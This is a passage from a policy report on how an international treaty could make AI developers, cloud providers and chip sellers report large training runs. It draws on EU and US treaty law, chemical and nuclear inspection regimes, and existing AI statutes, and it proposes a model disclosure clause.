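If a compute agreement copied this clause, the hypothetical training run in California and Norway could fall under two different regimes. Norway might legally require the data-centre owner to report chip-hours, while the United States might count a voluntary pledge by the developer as an appropriate measure. The records would then be impossible to compare, which defeats the purpose of collecting them from two sources. A disclosure agreement can let each state choose its own statute and penalties, but it has to specify what the company reports.

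The convention also wouldn't usually cover training runs, which are what a compute agreement is about. It doesn't apply to research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, and most of a training run happens before release. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, but only on its own measures. A separate clause has parties exchange "relevant and useful information" on AI, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. A government could share compute figures this way, but the clause applies only "as appropriate" and puts no duty on companies.

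Any party can leave the European convention on about three months' notice, which is ordinary. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it. An amendment takes effect once every party has accepted it, which would be unworkable for a reporting threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, cites one by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure for its technical annexes. If the Executive Council recommends a change, it is approved unless a state objects within 90 days. A compute agreement could put its threshold in an annex of this kind and keep the main text short. The European convention's preamble anticipates further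 instruments on specific issues, and one of those could deal with compute.

### The European Union

The EU can make agreements with other countries only where its treaties give it competence, the legal power to do so. Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists these cases. Article 3(2) sets out when the competence is exclusive, meaning that member states may not act by themselves, and one such case is an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

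That wording comes from the AETR case of 1971, which concerned an international agreement on the working hours of lorry crews. The Court of Justice held that once the Community had adopted common rules in a field, member states could no longer take on obligations toward other countries that affected those rules. As the EU adopts more internal legislation, it therefore takes over more of its member states' foreign policy.

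The AI Act gave the EU exclusive competence to conclude the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention and the Act overlap heavily in the people and activities they cover, which is enough for exclusive competence under the Court of Justice's case law. EU governments agreed in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which provides that only the Union should become a party and that the AI Act will be the main means of implementing the convention.

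Article 218 sets the procedure. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, authorises the signature. The Parliament then gives or refuses consent, and the Council concludes the agreement, in this case by qualified majority, so no single government could block it. Any of the institutions or a member state can ask the Court of Justice beforehand whether a draft is lawful, as the Parliament did with an agreement on passenger data with Canada. For the AI convention, the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU took 20 months to go from signature to ratification, with most of the legislation already in place.

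The EU alone would probably also have authority over the core of a compute agreement. Developers already notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP that they offer in the EU, and a treaty duty to report the same models to another government would clearly affect that rule. Authority over an inventory of every AI chip in Europe is less clear, because the AI Act doesn't require one. The Act also doesn't cover models that developers keep for internal use outside the EU market. If the agreement went far enough beyond the Act, member states could claim authority over part of it, and it might become a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and its members join together. Each of the 27 members then ratifies it under its own constitution. The EU's trade agreement with Canada is mixed, and several national parliaments had still not approved it eight years after it was signed in 2016. In its decision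 on the convention, the Council stated that the division of powers for any future AI agreement depends on the features of that agreement.

The larger difficulty is national security, which the EU's founding treaties leave to each member state. In its decision on the convention, the Council told the Commission not to take a position on national-security uses of AI, or even discuss them, in the Conference of the Parties. The United States and China would very likely treat compute reports as a security matter. European negotiators would want to present the same agreement as a market rule, because the Commission could then speak for all member states and the Council could approve the agreement by qualified majority. An agreement on foreign and security policy would require unanimity in the Council.

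Negotiators also need to settle early how many votes the EU will have. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. China and the United States would have one vote each in a body that decided on inspections or thresholds, and they might not accept the EU having 27.

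### The United States

An American president has three ways to commit the country, and they differ in who else has to approve:

- The Constitution's own procedure is a treaty, for which two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. That is 67 votes if everyone attends.
- A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses, either before or after the President makes it. Trade agreements usually take this form, and Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles this way in 1972. In practice the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills.
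- The President makes a sole executive agreement without asking Congress, on the strength of powers that the Constitution gives the office directly.

All three can bind the United States toward other countries, but they may not bind a company directly. Bradley (2009), in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, explains that although the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, American courts since 1829 have enforced a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it operates as domestic law without further legislation.

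The leading modern case is *Medellin v. Texas*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2008. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas for murder, had not been told, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court held that the international judgment wasn't enforceable domestic law, and that a president can't turn a treaty that isn't self-executing into one that is, because that job belongs to Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the United States remained in breach of its obligation.

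To decide whether a treaty is self-executing, the US Supreme Court began with its text and gave great weight to the executive branch's reading. A compute treaty in which each party "undertakes to require" declarations would therefore clearly need a statute. If the treaty instead provided that developers "shall file" them, an American court might conceivably enforce it without one, but that possibility would be a poor basis for a compliance system.

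The Senate often approves treaties on the condition that they are not self-executing, and American courts have generally held that a treaty can't create a crime or appropriate public money without legislation from Congress.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids the need for a separate implementing law, because Congress can put the companies' duty to disclose into the same act that approves the agreement. It also needs seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, though it must pass the House too. This looks like the most sensible American route for a duty on private firms, since the House would have to vote on a treaty's implementing law anyway.

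A sole executive agreement is the quickest instrument to conclude and the weakest. The President can use it to promise only what existing law already allows. Existing law might allow some required disclosure, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI reporting relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government collect information from industry. Whether a president could then send the results to Beijing is a separate question. Such an agreement is also easy to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A Senate vote would not prevent this, since presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A statute is more durable because it stays in force until Congress repeals it.

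Two other cases concern how far Congress can go when it carries out a treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, even though Congress might have lacked the power to pass it without the treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, because she spread chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The Court read the law narrowly and held that it didn't cover a local assault. It left *Missouri v. Holland* standing, though some justices wanted to limit it. Neither case should pose much of a problem for a compute agreement, because a $240 million training run is interstate commerce, which Congress could regulate without a treaty. But given *Bond*, the implementing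 law should state clearly whom it covers.

U.S. states cannot make a binding agreement on their own if the federal government does not act. California has its own AI law, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties and lets them make agreements with foreign powers only if Congress consents. Governors sign non-binding memoranda with other countries, and California could publish the information it collects under that law, but it could not promise China a regular supply of declarations.

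An executive agreement can even override a state's disclosure law. California once required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because it conflicted with the policy behind the President's agreements with Germany and other countries on settling such claims. A president who made a compute agreement with China might therefore be able to block a stricter California reporting rule, even if the president lacked the power to impose a federal one.

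### China and the United Kingdom

The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ratification for several kinds of agreement, including political treaties and agreements that conflict with Chinese law. A compute agreement with the United States would almost certainly need ratification. The Standing Committee is unlikely to refuse a treaty that the leadership has signed, so the delay would come in Washington.

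China's constitution doesn't settle whether treaties apply directly to companies, and the government generally issues domestic rules to implement them. The State Council can issue these as regulations, without a vote of the legislature. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American negotiator could reasonably ask for the Chinese regulation to be in place before the first exchange of reports, and a Chinese negotiator could ask the same about an act of Congress.

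In the United Kingdom, the government makes treaties, but a 2010 statute requires ministers to lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. Each objection by the House of Commons starts another 21 days, so a determined majority could delay ratification indefinitely. A treaty doesn't change anyone's duties under UK law until Parliament legislates, so governments usually get the necessary statute passed before ratifying, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. The UK signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature but hasn't ratified it.

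### The powers of the receiving body

If the other party to the agreement is an international organisation, that organisation also needs the legal power to enter into it. An international organisation has only the powers that its member states give it, either expressly or because it can't do its job without them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of using nuclear weapons. The Court held that the organisation's work covered the health effects of using them, but not whether their use was lawful.

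The existing bodies that people suggest for AI would need new powers from their member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency has experienced inspectors, but its statute is about nuclear energy. The OECD could run a compulsory version of the Hiroshima questionnaire for its members, but China isn't one of them. A new agency would need a founding treaty that lets it receive declarations, keep them confidential, ask for clarification and send inspectors. If drafters leave out one of these provisions, a company or its government can lawfully refuse a request that depends on it.

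Two governments can carry out an agreement without an international organisation by sending declarations to each other's national authorities and discussing problems in a joint commission, as the United States and Russia did under New START. This saves a good deal of drafting, but neither side has a neutral party to which it can show sensitive figures.

American law also limits the effect of decisions that treaty parties make later. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had taken after the United States joined were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. If a conference of the parties to a disclosure agreement lowered its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, American developers whose training runs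 fell between the two figures would have no new disclosure duty until the United States changed its own rule. Congress could shorten the wait by letting the Commerce Department adopt revised thresholds by regulation.

### What the draft treaties would have companies hand over

Researchers have drafted or outlined several agreements that go well beyond the Council of Europe's. Most are meant to stop dangerous AI development, with disclosure as a means to that end. Four of them differ considerably in what a company would have to disclose.

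| Draft | What companies would hand over | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Locations of AI chips; details of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, for approval and monitoring | Authorities of a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Access for audits of models, information security and governance | A network of national AI safety institutes |
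| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti and Wasil) | The main provision is a ban on runs above 10^21 FLOP | An agency that states would negotiate later |
| International AI agency (Belfield) | Data-centre usage reports and risk assessments | National regulators, which the agency would monitor |

The MIRI draft has the most extensive requirements. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips, using mandatory reporting as one source among several, and then monitor how their owners use them. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Both countries could also verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and under this arrangement much of an American company's sensitive information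 would be open to its main foreign rivals. The present Congress seems very unlikely to give a council with a Chinese member a say over American training runs.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require companies to accept audits once they pass a compute threshold. National institutes such as the American CAISI would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Because these institutes already exist, a network of them would be easier to set up than a new organisation. However, each institute has only the powers its domestic law gives it, and CAISI currently can't order a pause. The treaty would therefore depend on every participating legislature giving its institute the power to halt a private company's work.

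The compute-cap treaty, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023, has by far the lowest threshold, 10^21 FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. At the prices used for the earlier comparison, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400 to rent, and all eight of the small models in the European Commission's guidelines exceed it. The cap would cover even more small projects than the MIRI draft's lower threshold. Until states had negotiated the agency, companies would deal only with their own governments.

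Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal would keep company records at the national level more than the others would. National regulators would collect reports on data-centre use, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country's system was good enough. A second agreement would cut off the supply of advanced chips to countries without a certified system. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal by Robert Trager and others, which would also certify jurisdictions and sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

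Certifying governments would appeal to the United States because the agency could do much of its work without seeing what OpenAI or Anthropic is training. But it also depends heavily on trusting national regulators. If China's regulator failed to catch a Chinese developer's false declaration, the agency might certify the regulatory system that accepted it. The agency would need at least some company-level figures to sample, and some governments would resist providing even those.

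## Making a treaty duty bind a private developer

A treaty is a promise between governments and doesn't usually bind companies. If the United States promised China that American developers would report their training runs, and OpenAI then filed nothing, China would have a complaint against the United States but none against OpenAI.

The best-known exception concerns railway pay. After the First World War, Danzig (now Gdańsk, Poland) was a free city under the protection of the League of Nations, and Poland ran its railways. In October 1921 the two governments agreed on terms for the Danzig railway officials who moved into Polish service. The governments later disagreed over whether those officials could sue the Polish railways in Danzig's courts for money due under the agreement. Poland argued that it had made promises only to Danzig, and that the agreement gave the officials no rights until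 Poland wrote it into Polish law.

The League asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, for an opinion. In *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), the judges accepted Poland's general principle that an international agreement can't, as such, create rights and duties for private individuals. But they held that governments may intend a treaty to lay down "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations", which national courts can then enforce. The judges found that intention in the wording of the agreement and in how the two sides had applied it, so the officials could sue.

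A drafter could try to use this exception by writing a compute treaty that addresses developers directly. The Danzig case offers weak support for this, because the officials were claiming a benefit and a developer would be resisting a burden. Few courts would fine a company under a treaty that the national legislature never enacted, and an American court would first ask whether the treaty was self-executing. Governments that want records from private firms have generally instead passed a domestic law, given an international body the power to make rules for companies, or had the body sign contracts with them.

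### One factory under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on domestic law to bind private companies. It would cover a hypothetical Ohio plant that made 5,000 tonnes of acetone in 2025. Acetone is an ordinary solvent, but the convention covers large producers of organic chemicals because some of their equipment could also make weapons.

Article VI obliges the United States to declare such plants every year but places no duty on their owners. Article VII fills part of the gap by requiring each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, to make violations a crime, and to set up a national authority. Each state decides how to get the information for its declarations.

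Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private producers through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which requires anyone in the United States who produces the relevant chemicals to keep records and submit reports. The State Department leads the national authority, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for industry and collects the forms. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, does the equivalent work under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

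According to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, American regulations require a plant to declare its activity if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that aren't on the convention's lists, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The Ohio plant is well over the first threshold, so its owner files a declaration by the end of February with the plant's name, location and main activities. The convention requires output only as a range, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the owner doesn't have to name acetone. A compute treaty could easily copy this, using ranges of FLOP instead of tonnes.

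BIS combines the declarations, and the government sends them by 31 March to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate in The Hague. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), the United States sent its figures for this type of plant on 28 March 2025 and China on 21 March. So American and Chinese companies already report, through their governments, to an international body to which both countries belong.

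Making more than 200 tonnes also exposes the Ohio plant to inspection. If the OPCW selects it, the US government gets 120 hours' notice and the inspectors normally have 24 hours on site. Plant staff first give a briefing they have written. The inspectors then check that the declaration was accurate and the plant isn't secretly making any chemicals on Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous ones. If the owner refuses entry, officials need a warrant. A plant that cut its output in 2026 can tell BIS by 14 December and avoid an inspection in early 2027 based on old figures.

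A compute treaty should not copy the American law's timing or its small fines. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 without an implementing law, and American companies began filing only in 2000, so for about three years the government owed declarations that it had no way of collecting. The 1998 act set maximum fines of $5,000 for a record-keeping violation and $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, before later adjustments for inflation. Fines of that size would do little to deter a developer that has spent $240 million on a training run, though knowing violations can also bring up to a year in prison, which a plant manager would take seriously.

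### How well the chemical system works

Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 166 of its 193 member states report having an implementing law, and 130 report one that covers all the basic measures, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). All but one have a national authority, so many have an office to receive reports but lack the full set of laws to support it. Only 118 say they have fully provided for inspectors' access to plants, although some of the others have no plants to inspect.

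Filing is less reliable than the laws would suggest. By the end of March 2026, 90 states with something to declare had filed for 2024, 21 of them late. Ireland and Singapore were only days late, filing on 2 and 4 April 2025, but Kuwait was almost a year late. Such delays don't matter much for annual totals of acetone, but a notice of a training run that arrives a year late is useless, because the model will be finished and probably replaced.

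A compute agreement between only the United States and China would need far fewer laws, and both countries have shown that they can collect industry reports on chemicals and send them on time. The weak cases in the OPCW's tables matter more when considering where developers might move their training. Ireland and Singapore, which have large data-centre industries, told the OPCW that they expected to be late again in 2026.

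The convention's system for updating its chemical lists is more worrying. In November 2019 the members added several nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020. By July 2025, according to OPCW, only 82 states had put the change into domestic law or had laws that adopted it automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not reported what they had done. Members of an AI treaty could therefore lower its compute threshold in six months, and five years later the old figure could still apply to companies in many of their countries. The best remedy, where the constitution permits it, is for each implementing law to refer to the treaty's annex "as amended".

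Inspections are few compared with the number of companies that file. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants like the one in Ohio and 11 were at facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though OPCW (2025) described the 2027 budget as preliminary. India (2025) objected to calling the higher figure an increase, because the inspectorate carried out 241 inspections annually before the pandemic. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that even the 210 inspections approved for 2026 might not be feasible because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in some member states.

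Compute would be easier to inspect in one respect, since there are far fewer large developers than large chemical plants. Inspection need not be expensive either, as the OPCW's entire budget for 2026 is about €83 million, less than half the assumed rental cost of the California run.

### What the nuclear Additional Protocol adds

The chemical declarations mostly concern production. Nuclear safeguards have reached further into private research, which is closer to what an AI agreement would cover.

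Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. More than 140 states now have one in force.

Under Article 2, a state reports research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved. It also reports companies that make sensitive parts, such as centrifuge rotor tubes. Every quarter, it tells the agency the contents, quantity, export date and intended place of use of each shipment of listed equipment. The agency can ask the importing government to confirm the delivery. A compute agreement would need very similar rules for AI chips.

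The protocol requires a government to report research that it funds, authorises or controls, but only to "make every reasonable effort" to provide information about sensitive research that a private firm pays for itself. That made sense in 1997, when governments ran or paid for most of the work that mattered. In AI, it would put nearly all of the leading developers under the weaker rule. A compute treaty has to state the duty without the "reasonable effort" qualification, and the implementing law has to give officials the power to carry it out.

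Governments can require more domestically than the protocol does, and American regulations make private firms report some of this research to BIS. The United States signed its protocol in 1998, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. The United States kept the right to exclude activities that bear on national security. China's protocol is narrower and mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, so the two governments don't report the same things. Negotiators who want comparable compute figures would need to avoid such differences.

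### Rules that reach the company without a national law

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, binds operators without any national parliament having to pass a law first. Article 78 of its treaty obliges anyone who operates an installation that produces or uses nuclear fuel to declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. Article 79 directs the Commission to require operating records. A Commission regulation specifies the accounts required, including regular reports sent directly to the Commission on how much nuclear material enters and leaves each site.

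The Commission can also punish the operator. Article 83 lets it issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. In 1990 a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, sent enriched uranium to the United States in containers it believed were empty. The Commission put the company under administration, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. In 2006 the Commission issued a warning to the operator of Sellafield, in England, about its accounting for nuclear material.

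Euratom is the strongest of the precedents. An operator can't argue that its government failed to pass a law, and a government can't quietly decline to prosecute a national champion. But it works because member states have given the European Commission power over companies on their territory and accept a common court. When Britain left Euratom, it had to pass a new statute and make its own nuclear regulator responsible for safeguards. The United States and China share no such institution and show no sign of wanting one, and the United States would not realistically let a Chinese official put OpenAI under administration.

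Among European states, the same method could work for compute, since the AI Act already applies directly to companies. Elsewhere, a treaty could still borrow Euratom's sanctions. Taking away nuclear material stops an operator from doing the regulated activity, and suspending a developer's access to new chips would have a similar effect. A national authority could impose that penalty itself.

### Duties that a company accepts by contract

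An international body can also bind a company by signing a contract with it, provided it controls something that the company wants.

The International Seabed Authority controls access to minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can explore there only with a contract from the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The Authority's standard terms require the company to report on its exploration work, results and spending within 90 days of the end of each calendar year. The company must also accept inspectors on its ships. For serious and persistent violations, the Authority can fine the company or suspend or end its contract.

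A contract between a company and an international body doesn't remove the need for domestic law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state can't meet its responsibilities just by signing a contract with the company. It must also have laws and regulations that make the company comply. A contract also gives an international body a hold over a company only while nobody else offers the same thing on easier terms. In April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, applied for permission to mine the international seabed under the law of the United States, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

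The World Health Organization (WHO) uses contracts to get commitments from influenza vaccine makers. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011, was the compromise. A manufacturer that receives virus samples from WHO's laboratory network signs an agreement in return. A vaccine maker picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserving at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Each agreement binds the company that signs it, even though the framework itself isn't a treaty.

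No international body has anything comparable to offer AI developers, who buy their chips from private suppliers, collect their own data, and hire their own staff. A body could try to create something valuable, such as a recognised safety certificate or time on a large shared cluster, but the companies whose reports matter most are the least likely to need either. National governments have more to offer, and could require compute reports from any company that wants a defence contract, a data centre permit or a licence to import chips. A developer that wanted none of these would still not have to report, so contracts are better as a supplement to a law than as a substitute for one.

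### Which AI laws could carry the duty

Several AI laws already require developers to keep or report information, though lawmakers wrote them for purposes other than implementing a compute treaty.

| Law | What developers already have to provide | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP; documentation, including training compute, when the Commission asks | Coverage of models that never reach the EU market; regular transmission abroad |
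| California SB 53 | Published safety framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Compute figures; a federal channel to other governments |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety framework and incident reports, within 72 hours for serious incidents | Compute figures; a federal channel to other governments |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Reports on large training runs and on the location and capacity of large clusters | A new legal basis; power to share the reports abroad |

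The EU AI Act comes closest. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under an annex must include the computing used in training, the training time and information about the data. The Commission can demand this documentation under Article 91, and it sent its first requests for information in August 2026. It can fine a developer that fails to answer, or gives incorrect or misleading answers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, two and a half times the cost of the California run.

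The EU AI Act doesn't cover models that never reach the EU market, and it does little to get records to regulators elsewhere. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an agreement that protects it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to share.

A company that publishes a model report under California's SB 53 reveals that it has crossed the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't have to say by how much. The law handles internal use better than the EU's does, because the largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. Adding chip-hours to that summary would be a modest change. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small.

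New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. Because states can't promise records to a foreign government, a treaty duty would still need a federal law. Congress could use the states' definitions, and companies would probably prefer one federal form to three state ones.

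The revoked federal order came closest to collecting the records an agreement would need. Under the Defense Production Act, it required reports on large training runs and from anyone with a computing cluster able to do 10^20 operations a second. The hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, would have met that threshold exactly. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and expected that at most about 15 companies would have to file. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

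A treaty would need a firmer legal basis than that order had. The Defense Production Act's information-gathering power is for national defence, the penalty for refusing is up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. But the proposed rule is a useful draft, and BIS, which wrote it, also handles chemical declarations and nuclear reports from industry. If Congress passed an implementing law for compute, BIS would be the obvious agency to receive the forms.

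### A model clause

The clause below combines the parts of these precedents that have worked. It assumes an agreement between governments, each of which would pass its own law to implement it. The figures would go in an annex so the parties could change them.

1. **Duty.** Each party shall require by law that a developer declare every covered training run to the national authority. The penalty for a missing or false declaration shall be large enough to deter, taking account of the cost of the run.
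2. **Developer.** A developer is a company that directs the training of a model, on its own chips or on rented ones. The duty applies to a developer that has its registered office or main place of business in the party's territory, or that trains there. It includes training by any company that the developer controls, in any country. Control means a majority of the votes or the power to direct the training.
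3. **Trigger.** The duty covers a run that uses, or that the developer expects to use, more than 10^26 FLOP or 70 million standard chip-hours. The total includes earlier training of the weights from which the run starts.
4. **Deadline.** The developer shall file a short notice before the run starts, or within 14 days of learning that a run will cross the trigger. It shall file a full declaration within 30 days after the run ends. The national authority shall forward each to the receiving body within 15 days.
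5. **Content.** The notice shall give the developer's name, a reference number for the run and its expected size as a range. The declaration shall add the types and number of chips, their locations, the dates, the total chip-hours and FLOP, the method of counting, and the parent of any distilled model. The developer shall keep the training record for five years.
6. **Military exclusion.** A party may exclude a run that its armed forces or intelligence agencies order solely for their own use. It shall report the total chip-hours of its excluded runs each year.

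The two triggers in the third paragraph describe the same run in different units. A standard chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of its peak takes about 69 million hours to do 10^26 operations. With both triggers, a developer can't avoid filing by understating its FLOP. The company in the earlier example, which used 216 million chip-hours but declared only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would still have to file.

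Requiring notice before the training run is the most debatable choice, because the timing of the notice can reveal a company's plans. As a compromise, the clause requires only a name, a number and a range at the start, and the details at the end.

Military work needs a narrow exclusion, because leading developers sell to defence ministries as well as to the public. Euratom's treaty exempts nuclear material once it is being specially prepared for defence needs, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Similarly, if the exclusion is limited to training runs conducted solely for military purposes, a general model's training run stays covered even if the company later sells access to the Pentagon.

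The yearly total of excluded chip-hours is included because a government could otherwise use the exclusion to hide almost anything. For example, it could call the hypothetical developer's 90-day run military and remove 216 million chip-hours from view with no trace. But the total would also be useful to a rival's military, so Washington and Beijing might both refuse to report it. If they did, the agreement would cover only the AI work that each government chose to classify as civilian.

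### A subsidiary that trains abroad

Suppose the California developer sets up a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates, which in this example hasn't joined the agreement. The subsidiary rents chips there and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A law modelled on the US statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably not cover an American developer's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, because that statute applies to persons located in the United States. The Convention requires states to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but only to natural persons. That requirement would cover an American engineer in Abu Dhabi but not an Emirati company with an American owner. The EU AI Act would apply only if the company offered the model in Europe.

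Under the model clause, the parent has to file because its main place of business is in California and it controls the company that did the training. The duty falls on the parent, so the United States doesn't need any power over the Emirati company. American tax law already works this way, requiring US shareholders to file information returns on foreign companies they control. Congress would still have to say clearly that the duty includes training abroad, because American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country.

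If the subsidiary were in Norway and Norway had joined, the subsidiary would have to file because it trained there, and the parent because it controls the subsidiary. The receiving body could use the reference number to see that the two declarations describe one run.

The clause works less well when the parent has less control. Suppose the developer owns 40% of a joint venture and an Emirati state fund owns the rest. If the developer's engineers choose the data and run the training, the developer directs the training and has to declare it. The developer could avoid this by giving the fund's staff a formal veto over the training plan and arguing that neither party directs the training alone. The implementing law could address this by presuming that a developer has control whenever it supplies most of the technical staff, unless it proves otherwise.

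Some Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries because American export controls keep them from buying the same chips at home. If a Chinese parent company declared a training run on these chips, it would tell a body that includes the United States where the chips are and how many it used. No sensible company would file an honest declaration if American officials could use it to close down the data centre. The two governments would have to settle beforehand whether declarations can serve as evidence for export enforcement, and the United States would probably be reluctant to give up that evidence.

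The clause fails entirely if the developer licenses its finished weights to an independent Emirati company and that company trains them further. The aggregation rule would put the new run above the threshold, since the total includes the compute used to train the original weights. But the company directing the training has no office, owner or computers in a member state, so nobody has a duty under the agreement to declare the run. The licensor might know roughly what its customer is doing, but the firm that sold or rented out the chips would have better records.

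## Reporting by cloud providers, chip sellers and data-centre owners

The Emirati company in the last example would have no duty to declare its training run, but other firms would know a good deal about it. The chip seller would have an invoice, and the data-centre owner would have a rental contract and an electricity bill. An agreement could require these suppliers to report, either alongside the developer or in its place.

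Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for giving cloud providers this role in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Few firms can rent out enough chips to train a leading model, so a government would deal with few companies. Those firms already keep most of the necessary records to bill customers and keep the machines running. The best reason is that the records come from someone other than the developer, so they can expose a false declaration.

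Reports from intermediaries shouldn't replace the developer's declaration, because a cloud provider can count chip-hours but can't tell which model another was distilled from or whether two jobs belonged to the same training run.

### What each supplier can see

| Intermediary | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Number and type of chips, buyer, delivery address | Where the chips went afterwards, who uses them |
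| Cloud provider | Customer's name and payment details, chips assigned, hours billed, location, power, network traffic | Code, data, model, purpose |
| Owner of a building where customers install their own chips | Tenant, location, power drawn | Exact number of chips, anything that runs on them |

Cloud providers can measure a customer's computing use more reliably than they can verify its identity. Heim and colleagues think it is very hard or impossible for customers to falsify the hardware-hours on their bills, but customers can fake much of their identifying information. A shell company with a real bank account might pass a simple identity check.

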